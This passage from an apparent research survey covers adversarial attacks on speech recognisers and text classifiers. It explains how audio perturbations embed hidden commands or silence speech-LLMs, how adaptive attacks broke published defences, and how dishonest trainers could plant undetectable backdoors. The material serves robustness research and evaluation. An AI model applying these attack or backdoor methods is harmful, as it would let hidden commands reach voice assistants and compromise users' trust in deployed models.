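The search starts with a generous limit $\tau$ on the loudness of the change. Whenever it finds a change that produces the target phrase, it lowers the limit and tries again, until it fails. Suppose it succeeds at −25 dB and −30 dB but fails at −32 dB. The success at −30 dB proves that the smallest change producing this phrase is no louder than −30 dB. The failure at −32 dB shows only that this search, with this loss and this number of steps, did not find one at −32 dB or below. Gradient descent can get stuck where every small step makes the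 loss worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere, so the true minimum might be −33 dB or −50 dB.

Carlini and Wagner then showed that their attack could succeed with less distortion than they had first reported. The CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already correct. If the target is "ABCD" and the model outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the search also adds distortion to make the "A" more certain. Their improved loss ignores a letter once it scores higher than every alternative, and gives extra weight to letters that are hard to produce. Starting from their existing adversarial examples, they used this loss to reduce the average distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB. For a recording whose loudest sample is 10,000, that lowers the largest change to any sample from 282 to 126.

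The quieter examples are guaranteed to work only if DeepSpeech takes the most likely symbol at each frame. They often fail if it uses beam search, which compares several possible transcriptions, so they may be quieter partly because the task was easier. But even for the simpler decoding method, the first search had found examples much louder than necessary, and there is no evidence that the second found the quietest possible ones.

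The distortion also depends on the goal:

| Goal | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Speech transcribed as a random phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB |
| The same, improved loss | −38 dB |
| Speech transcribed as 50 characters per second | −18 dB |
| Classical music transcribed as a phrase | −20 dB |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB |

Decibels are also an imperfect measure of what people hear, so a limit in decibels can exclude changes that people barely notice. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked listeners whether single clips contained any noise. Listeners reported noise in 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method and 19% of clean clips. Qin and colleagues' own attack used masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. They dropped the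 limit on the largest change and penalised only the parts of the added signal that the speech would not mask. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 clips they tried against Lingvo, another recogniser with LSTM layers, and listeners reported noise in only 23% of the clips they heard.

### Playing attacks over the air

Carlini and Wagner fed their recordings to DeepSpeech as files. The attack failed when a loudspeaker played the sound and a microphone recorded it, because echoes, background noise and the limits of the equipment altered the signal. Carlini and Wagner expected later work to overcome this.

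Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, made adversarial audio that still worked when played aloud by simulating playback during the search. They confined the added signal to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, added random noise, and simulated echoes using 615 measurements of how real spaces reflect sound. The search minimised the average loss over these simulated conditions, so the result did not depend on one room.

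Researchers tested two four-second music clips, one by Bach and one by the pop act Owl City, each with the target phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". For each of the six combinations, they found an altered version of the clip that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target in all ten playbacks, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. The sample was small because testing each combination took more than 18 hours.

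These attacks needed a much louder added signal. The music's average power was between 0.2 and 13.4 dB higher than the signal's, and at 0.2 dB the two are almost equally strong. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip, but none heard the hidden phrase without a list of options.

Qin and colleagues had a harder goal because their targets were full sentences. In simulated rooms, Carlini and Wagner's examples failed every time, and so did Qin and colleagues' own inaudible ones. Versions optimised for many simulated rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time, but people could hear the noise, and the attack still did not work fully over the air. *Imperio* (2019) reports successful targeted attacks in real rooms on Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with older methods, even when the attacker knew nothing about the room and the loudspeaker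 had no direct line to the microphone. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that Chen and Sakuma later succeeded at distances of up to 6 metres.

### One perturbation for many recordings

Carlini and Wagner also left open whether a single added signal could work on any recording, which would save the attacker from computing a new one each time. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found a faint signal that makes DeepSpeech mistranscribe most recordings. It also worked to a significant extent on a recogniser with a different design. Their attack was untargeted, but according to *DUAP* (2026), Zong and colleagues later developed a universal attack that forces a chosen transcription.

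The early universal signals usually had to line up precisely with the speech, which is difficult when someone is talking live. Later attackers avoided this by putting a short adversarial sound before the recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used this method on two models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. A fixed 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on almost every recording, but a 0.64-second sound never silenced it. A 0.64-second sound silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the model took the most likely word at each step, but on only 46% when it used beam search. With beam search, a 6.4-second sound silenced it on 81.1%.

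### Current recognisers

Attacks also work on recognisers that use transformers. Liao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) that Whisper-small's word error rate on LibriSpeech rises from 4.75% to 61% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the change within a limit. An attack designed to silence the model raises the rate to 99.5%. Several defences sharply reduce both error rates, but a new attack that alters learned speech features instead of the waveform evades them. In *SoundBreak* (2026), changing only the audio cut a multimodal model's accuracy on a set of audio-visual questions from 95.6% to 3.9%.

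In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0, which normally gets about 2% of words wrong on LibriSpeech. The added signal had at most a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covered. PGD, with access to the whole recording and the correct transcript, raised the error rate to 17%. Their own attack used only the first second of speech and a language model's guesses about what would come next, yet it raised the error rate to 35.6%. PGD had therefore missed changes that caused about twice as many errors.

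The same attack had almost no effect on Whisper-small when Xie and colleagues used signals made for another model, wav2vec 2.0. Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Liao and colleagues' much higher figures come from attacks that used Whisper-small's own gradients.

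## What follows when an attack fails?

The eight attacks that Ko and colleagues list are part of a comparison of ten ways to evaluate the robustness of recurrent networks. None of the eight comes with a robustness guarantee. A shortened version of the comparison looks like this:

| Work | Attack | Verification | Robustness guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight lines of attack work on LSTMs | Yes | No | No |
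| CLEVER | No | Yes | No |
| POPQORN | No | Yes | Yes |

However good an attack is, its failure does not prove that a model is robust, because an input it did not try may still fool the model. CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues, also gives no guarantee. It estimates the minimum adversarial distortion from how quickly the model's scores change near an input, and the estimate can be too high.

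### One example against all of them

To prove that a model is not robust on an input $x$ with correct label $y$, an attacker has to establish that something exists:

$$\text{there is an } \tilde{x} \in B(x) \text{ with } c(\tilde{x}) \neq y$$

One adversarial example does this, and anyone can check it by running the model once. Robustness is the opposite claim:

$$c(\tilde{x}) = y \text{ for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x)$$

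A million correct answers leave this claim open as long as one version remains unchecked.

Attacks therefore limit the minimum adversarial distortion from one side only, as in Carlini and Wagner's search for quieter signals. The same holds for a whole test set. Each success removes one input from those on which the model might be robust, so the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound has to come from certificates:

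$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Jia and colleagues measured upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy using 1,000 film reviews. They trained one LSTM on extra reviews with random word substitutions. It withstood a genetic attack on 33.0% of the test reviews, but they could not certify any of them, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 33.0%. They trained another LSTM to make certificates easier to obtain. It withstood the attack on 64.7% of the reviews and had certificates for 63.0%, so its robust accuracy was between those two figures.

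A claim about every allowed version also requires a fixed set of versions. In the original attack by Alzantot and colleagues, changing one word could alter which substitutes the attacker could use for other words, and the same word could change several times, so the meaning could drift. Jia and colleagues defined all substitutes relative to the original review and let each word change only once.

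### How much an attack leaves unchecked

Even with a fixed set, checking every version is usually infeasible. At a million checks per second, going through the $10^{31}$ versions of the median film review would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. The review with the most versions has $10^{271}$, and checking them all would take about $3 \times 10^{257}$ years.

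The genetic attack kept 60 candidates and ran for 40 rounds. If it tried ten substitutes for every candidate in every round, it would test 24,000 versions, or about one in $4 \times 10^{26}$ of the median review's versions.

Checking every possible change is even harder for sound than for text. A one-second recording with 16,000 samples has about $3^{16{,}000}$, or $10^{7{,}634}$, versions even if the attacker may move each sample by at most one step on its scale of 65,536 values.

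A certificate does not require checking every version of a text separately, because it rests on limits that hold for all versions at once. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network for certification and computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds. The genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews, and its failures did not prove that the network was robust on those reviews.

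### What repeated failure does prove

A run of failures does support one exact statistical statement, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, include in their analysis of attacks by paraphrase. Suppose an attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all inputs of some kind, and a researcher runs it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from them. The chance that every run fails is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were so high that this chance fell below some small number $d$, the researcher could reject that value of $p$. So if all $n$ runs fail, then with confidence $1-d$,

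$$p \le 1 - d^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/d)}{n}$$

For 300 failures and $d = 0.05$, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$. The researcher can be 95% confident that the attack would succeed on no more than about 1% of such inputs.

This bound applies to the procedure tested, not to the best possible attacker, because the formula doesn't account for how good the search was. An "attack" that returns every text unchanged would also fail 300 times out of 300 on texts that the model classifies correctly, and the formula would rightly put its success rate below 1%.

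Testing random versions of a single review has the same limit. If the model correctly classifies three million random versions of the median review, then with 95% confidence it misclassifies fewer than one in a million of all versions. That still allows for almost $10^{25}$ adversarial versions, and an attacker needs only one. Sampling can yield a proof if the model answers by a vote over random copies of the input, but the proof then applies only to the result of the vote.

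### When the candidates cover the whole set

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out when one could conclude something about every attacker from a failed search. In their threat model, the attacker targets one language model, while a second, the reference model, measures how far a paraphrase has moved from the original meaning. The attacker may go no further than a distance $\eta$. Near the original text, they replace the separate paraphrases with a continuous space of $q$ dimensions and treat both models as linear.

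In this simplified setting, the allowed changes form a ball of radius $\eta$. Let $s$ be the most that the target's score can change per unit of distance, and $\gamma$ the amount it must change before the answer flips. The best possible attacker can change the score by $\eta s$, and succeeds if $\eta s > \gamma$.

Now suppose the attacker's candidates are so dense that every point in a slightly smaller ball, of radius $\eta - \delta$, has a candidate within distance $\delta$. The most harmful point in the smaller ball moves the score by $(\eta-\delta)s$. Its nearest candidate is at most $\delta$ away, so it gives up at most $\delta s$ of that movement. The best candidate therefore moves the score by at least

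$$(\eta - 2\delta)\,s$$

If even this candidate does not flip the answer, then $(\eta - 2\delta)s$ is less than $\gamma$, and no change of size up to $\eta - 2\delta$ can flip it. With $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a failed search proves robustness up to a distance of 0.8. The proof holds within the linear model, which only approximates the real one.

The difficulty is that the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the dimension $q$. Each candidate covers a ball of radius 0.1, so covering a ball of radius 0.9 takes at least $(0.9/0.1)^q = 9^q$ candidates. That is 81 in two dimensions, about 3.5 billion in ten, and about $3 \times 10^{30}$ in 32, the number of dimensions in one of the researchers' own experiments. Drawing candidates at random does not avoid this growth. The researchers' guarantee for random candidates also requires a continuous distribution, which excludes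 programs that generate actual paraphrases.

An attacker can do much better by searching only along the direction in which the target's score changes fastest. In the linear model, a few points on that line are enough. But the direction depends on the classifier, and real paraphrases may not lie near the line.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial text, using up to 40 generated paraphrases for each of 185 sentences. With four paraphrases per sentence, the search flipped the answer on at most about 11% of sentences at the distances they tested. That maximum rose to about 31% with 25 paraphrases and about 39% with all of them, still far below the 97% that the linear model predicted.

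Part of that gap arises because the linear model overstates what an attacker can do. But the paraphrases also covered little of the critical direction. Even at the larger distances, the longest stretch without a paraphrase typically spanned about 83% of the allowed range. Anyone who had stopped at four candidates would have reported that 89% of the sentences withstood the attack.

### Could a better search settle the question?

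A failed attack can prove that a model is robust to a small set of perturbations if the researcher tries every version of the input and the model is always right. In one day, at a million checks per second, a researcher could test every version of a text in which 36 words have one substitute each, or 11 words have eight each. Most reviews have far more versions than this.

Jia and colleagues considered making the set smaller by having the model treat each word and its substitutes as the same word, so that every review would have only one version. But because substitutes have substitutes of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", would merge into one. The model would be robust to substitutions but useless for judging reviews, because it could not tell these words apart.

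Some sets are too large to enumerate but have a structure that a program can exploit. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier for networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Once the case is fixed at each unit, the network is linear and the problem is easy. A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of cases, but Reluplex delays splitting each unit into its two cases, and often the split is never needed. The method is sound and complete, so given enough time it ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

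Katz and colleagues tested the verifier Reluplex on prototype networks for a system that prevents collisions between unmanned aircraft. For one input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that there were none at 0.025. The minimum adversarial distortion for that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05. An attack alone could have established only the upper bound. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Some checks of other properties over larger regions ran out of time and, like failed attacks, did not prove that the properties hold.

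### How hard an exact answer is

These slow cases are due to the difficulty of the problem as well as to weaknesses in Reluplex. Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching an $\ell_\infty$ ball for an adversarial example is a problem of this kind.

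Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, the solver must make every clause in a list true at once, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to compute

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\big)$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output is $n$ exactly when the puzzle is solved. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. No such method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

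In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in this proof. Inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, and the component that Katz and colleagues had added to exclude the values in between let 0.5 through. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}| - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a program can then try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

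Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every ReLU network, but a method could still be fast on many of the networks people use.

Proving that a network is robust means showing that no input satisfies the constraints for a successful attack. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A fragile network always has short evidence of its fragility that anyone can check quickly, but robust networks cannot all have equally short and checkable proofs of robustness unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Faster programs would not remove this difference.

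LSTM gates use the sigmoid and tanh functions instead of ReLUs, and for these even less is certain. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm for exactly verifying networks that may contain both functions exists if and only if some procedure can settle every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a procedure exists, and the *Lecture Notes*, from April 2026, still list the question as open.

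LSTMs multiply one unit's output by another's, unlike the networks Isac and colleagues studied. Tarski's question already includes multiplication, so the kind of procedure he asked about would also work for an LSTM that reads a sequence of fixed length. If researchers accept a small error in the computed scores, the verification problem for sigmoid networks becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

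### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model can also be fragile in a way that no practical search would reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the model's decision by changing an application very slightly, so every application would have an adversarial example.

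One construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so ordinary inputs practically never pass the check.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers every training procedure, including those for LSTMs. A tester who can only query the model cannot distinguish it from the honest version in feasible time. Someone who reads the code might recognise the signature check but still could not find an input that triggers it.

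Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions, where the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the output layer. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of detecting in noisy data a faint pattern that involves only a few variables.

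Suppose a training method of one of these kinds produced models with no adversarial examples. The backdoored version of such a model would have an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust model. Any practical attack would therefore fail on the backdoored model as reliably as on the robust one.

Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates. A sound verifier that certified the honest model would have to reject the backdoored one, and the different results would reveal the backdoor. So if a backdoor is undetectable even to a tester with all the weights, no efficient, sound verifier can certify the honest model.

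These theorems show that such models can exist, but not that they are common. They assume a trainer who plants the weakness on purpose, and the stronger theorem does not cover LSTMs trained in the usual way. Averaging a model's answers over random changes to the input also protects against a backdoor without anyone having to find it. The averaged model resists changes up to a chosen size, whatever the original contains.

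### What a failed attack is evidence of

A failed attack is still evidence of robustness, and it is stronger evidence if the attack was likely to succeed against a fragile model. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain input has an adversarial example. If the attack succeeds in 95% of cases where an adversarial example exists, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it succeeds in only half of such cases, a failure lowers the probability to 33%.

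Researchers rarely know how often an attack succeeds on inputs that have an adversarial version, because measuring this requires inputs for which they already know whether one exists. A stronger attack can show that a weaker one's success rate was low. For example, Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm showed that their greedy search had succeeded on at most 54% of the reviews that had an adversarial version.

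Researchers need certificates to show that a model is robust on most of the inputs where an attack fails. Certificates show that Jia and colleagues' certifiably trained LSTM was robust on at least 97% of the reviews where the attack failed. For the LSTM trained with random substitutions, nobody knows how often the attack failed only because it missed an adversarial version of the review.

If experts who know a model's weights and defence spend weeks attacking it without success, someone with less knowledge and time will probably fail too. The operator of a spam filter may care more about this than about whether an adversarial example exists among $10^{31}$ versions. But attackers can adopt better methods, as they did when they moved from one-step to iterative attacks on DeepSpeech. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend that researchers report the search procedure along with the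 failed attack.

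## How often has a failed attack turned out to be a weak attack?

Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report how accurate the model remains. Others have repeated many of these tests with stronger attacks, and most of the defences did much worse. The record is longest for image classifiers, where researchers first worked out why so many attacks had failed.

### Misleading gradients in image models

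In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks overcame six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the designers had chosen.

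A defence can spoil the gradient by rounding every number in the input, say to one decimal place. Changing a number from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. But changing the number to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so larger changes still reach the model. The attacker can run the defence normally to get the model's answer, then compute the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps.

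Other defences alter the input at random, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, but an attacker can average the gradient over many runs. In a third group, the computation is so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large, and the attacker has to search over different variables whose gradients are more stable. WaveRNN, the LSTM voice classifier that Gong and Poellabauer attacked, had vanishing gradients, though nobody intended them as a defence.

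Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

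An attack that works properly should not produce these results. With no limit on the change, for instance, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But the absence of all five signs doesn't prove that the gradients are useful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as conclusive, because it does not cover every case.

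### Adaptive attacks that were not strong enough

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and overcame all of them, although almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. The successful attacks rarely needed new techniques.

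One of the 13 defences combines several image classifiers and trains them to differ from one another. Its designers had reported an accuracy of 48.4% under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their attacks took only ten steps, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the search had stopped too early. They strengthened it in stages, keeping the same model and the same limit on the change:

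| Attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Designers' evaluation | 48.4% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The second attack repeated | 0% |

The model was robust on none of the images tested. A researcher using only the first attack might reasonably have concluded that it was robust on 10% of them, because running more than 250 steps made no further difference and the search seemed to have converged. The second attack succeeded because it searches in the opposite direction, from a distant misclassified image towards the original.

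### Checking an attack against every possible version

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) made some perturbation sets small enough to check completely, which let them measure how many fragile texts an attack misses. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks that judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and sorted news articles by subject.

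In the typing-error tests, the attacker could replace a letter with one neighbouring letter on the keyboard, making up to three changes in a review sentence or two in a news article. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951. The review sentence with the most versions had about 1.4 million. In a separate test, the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms, which gave at most 5,136 versions.

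Huang and colleagues attacked each text with HotFlip, the gradient-guided method described earlier, then ran the model on every version. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which here meant adding HotFlip's adversarial examples to the training data.

| Test and training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Fragile texts that HotFlip exposed |
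|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, typing errors, ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Reviews, typing errors, adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| Reviews, synonyms, ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| Reviews, synonyms, adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |
| News, typing errors, ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| News, typing errors, adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |

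The last column is calculated from the other three. In the first row, HotFlip fooled the model on 79.8 − 36.5 = 43.3% of all sentences. An adversarial version existed for 79.8 − 10.3 = 69.5%, so HotFlip exposed 43.3 / 69.5 = 62% of the fragile sentences.

For the model that read film reviews character by character, adversarial training doubled accuracy under HotFlip but raised true robust accuracy only to 25.8%. Most of the apparent improvement came from adversarial examples that still existed but that HotFlip no longer found. One of these changed "seen" to "sern" in the sentence above, which flipped the model's answer from negative to positive.

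For this model, a failed HotFlip attack was almost no evidence of robustness. Of the sentences the model classified correctly, 67% had an adversarial version, compared with 66% of those that also withstood HotFlip.

HotFlip's figures were much closer for synonyms, within about two percentage points of the true robust accuracy, so a heuristic attack can come close to the worst case when the set of possible versions is small. Huang and colleagues found larger gaps for larger sets, but models trained for certification had little or no gap. Checking every version became infeasible with more than three typing errors in a review sentence or more than two in a news article.

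### Text defences under a common test

Designers of text defences often use different attacks, synonym lists and limits, so their results are hard to compare. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested 11 defences on the transformer BERT under one set of rules. The attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word, change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and make a limited number of queries. Each attacked text also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as scored by an automatic measure.

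Three of the defences, SAFER, DNE and ASCC, prepare the model for substitutions from a list of synonyms. Their designers had given them the same list the attacker used. Li and colleagues tested the defences with that list and with a different, overlapping one. The table shows each defence's accuracy on news articles under TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most influential words first. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

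| Defence | Attacker's list known | Attacker's list unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Each defence lost more than half of its advantage over undefended BERT. The earlier results applied to an attacker whose vocabulary the defender already knew, so they were not necessarily wrong.

Li and colleagues also found that a defence can mislead an attacker who never uses gradients. SAFER makes many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the model's answers. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores for the copies and 78.6% when it used voting instead. The same switch raised the accuracy of a similar defence, which hides 5% of the words in each copy, from 21.5% to 68.6%.

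TextFooler chooses which words to replace by tracking the score of the correct class. If nearly all the copies vote the same way, replacing one word may leave the vote unchanged even though it has brought many copies closer to an error. The attack then detects no progress and drops that word. Some of the improvement may be real, but nobody had an attack on voting systems good enough to tell. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing such a defence.

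### Training against one attack and facing another

A defence can also do well because its designers tested it only on the kind of attack they had trained it to resist. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, their paper on a software library for attacking and training text models. They trained an LSTM sentiment classifier on adversarial examples from DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces characters. This raised the model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.46% to 44.74%, but its accuracy under TextFooler, which replaces whole words, rose only from 2.23% to 13.42%.

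Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, studied ten ways of corrupting spelling, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, inserted symbols and letters that look alike. They tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on three tasks. Their table of average gains from adversarial training, in percentage points, shows how much depends on knowing the attack:

| Training data | Labelling parts of speech | Entailment | Toxic comments |
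|---|---|---|---|
| The same attack as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| A mixture of all the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One attack, averaged over all pairings | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on one attack sometimes made a model worse against another. A model trained on fully shuffled words became about 8 points worse at labelling parts of speech when the test text contained many inserted symbols. Eger and Benz chose the corruptions at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones, so even the gains against known attacks are weak evidence of robustness in the worst case.

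HotFlip missed adversarial examples inside the perturbation set. TextFooler, however, makes changes that a character attack does not cover, so its successes do not refute a claim of robustness that covers only misspellings.

### Speech defences before and after

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tried to remove adversarial signals by altering the recording before the model received it. They lowered the sampling rate and then restored it, rounded each sample to a multiple of 256, or replaced each sample with the median of its neighbours. These defences appeared effective against an attack on a model that recognises one-word commands, reducing the attack's success rate from 84% to between 2% and 3%.

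They then attacked DeepSpeech with adapted versions of Carlini and Wagner's method, using 50 recordings from each of two collections:

| Defence | Original attack on commands | Adaptive attack on DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Adaptive attack on DeepSpeech, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 3.2% | 92% | 90% |
| Rounding | 2.1% | 98% | 100% |
| Median smoothing | 2.7% | 98% | 96% |

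The columns can't be compared directly because both the model and the attack changed. But the defences had also helped DeepSpeech against the original version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, bringing its transcriptions closer to what the speaker had said.

Yang and colleagues adapted the attack to rounding by building the added signal from multiples of 256. When samples are rounded to the nearest multiple of 256, 1,000 becomes 1,024. Adding 100 makes no difference because 1,100 also rounds to 1,024. Adding 256 gives 1,256, which rounds to 1,280, so the whole change survives.

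To get past the defences, the attacker used a louder added signal. On LibriSpeech, the signal rose from −36 dB without a defence to −11 dB with rounding, which made it about 18 times as large. With the other two defences, it was four to five times as large as without a defence. Rounding may therefore make an attack easier to hear, although a better search might find quieter signals.

Yang and colleagues were more confident in a detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcription. The two usually match for ordinary speech. One recording had been altered to produce "this is an adversarial example", but its first half alone produced "thes on adequate".

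The detector scored about 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating attacked recordings from clean ones. Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on it. One altered only the first part of the recording and succeeded 2% of the time. Another targeted the full recording and its first part together, but the detector still scored about 0.87 when it cut the recording at a random point. They concluded that the detector could resist adaptive attacks.

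Tramèr and colleagues doubted this result because the attacks had failed even with no limit on loudness. They wrote a very similar attack, which alters a recording so that DeepSpeech transcribes the whole as the target phrase and the first quarter, half and three-quarters as the matching beginnings of that phrase. This attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time, even when the detector cut the recordings at random points. The largest change to any sample in a recording had a median size of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for attacks on DeepSpeech without the detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a programming error in the earlier attack but could not check because its code was not public.

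### Defences that held up

The same problem has appeared in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) overcame 12 defences, with success rates above 90% in most cases, although most of the defences had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

However, these re-tests do not show that every empirical defence fails. Researchers have more reason to re-test a defence that looks suspicious, and a failure is easier to publish than a confirmation. This objection applies less to the ICLR 2018 study, which covered nearly all the relevant defences at one conference and found that two of the nine did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

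One of those two was adversarial training with PGD, whose designers had already checked for all five warning signs. Athalye and colleagues' attacks left the model with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did not invalidate the designers' claims. The model resisted small changes to every pixel, but such training gives only limited protection when the attacker measures changes by another norm.

Adversarial training also still provided some robustness after Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence built on it. This defence mixes each image with others before classifying it, and its designers had reported roughly 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. A better attack reduced that to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% that the underlying adversarially trained model achieved alone, so the mixing had added very little.

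For text, Li and colleagues got their best results with FreeLB++, their variant of adversarial training, which changes word embeddings instead of using any particular attack's word substitutions. It raised BERT's accuracy on news articles under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5% without reducing its accuracy on unaltered articles. This is weaker evidence than the image results because the number of queries was limited, and an attacker allowed more queries might succeed more often.

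### When a successful attack does not count

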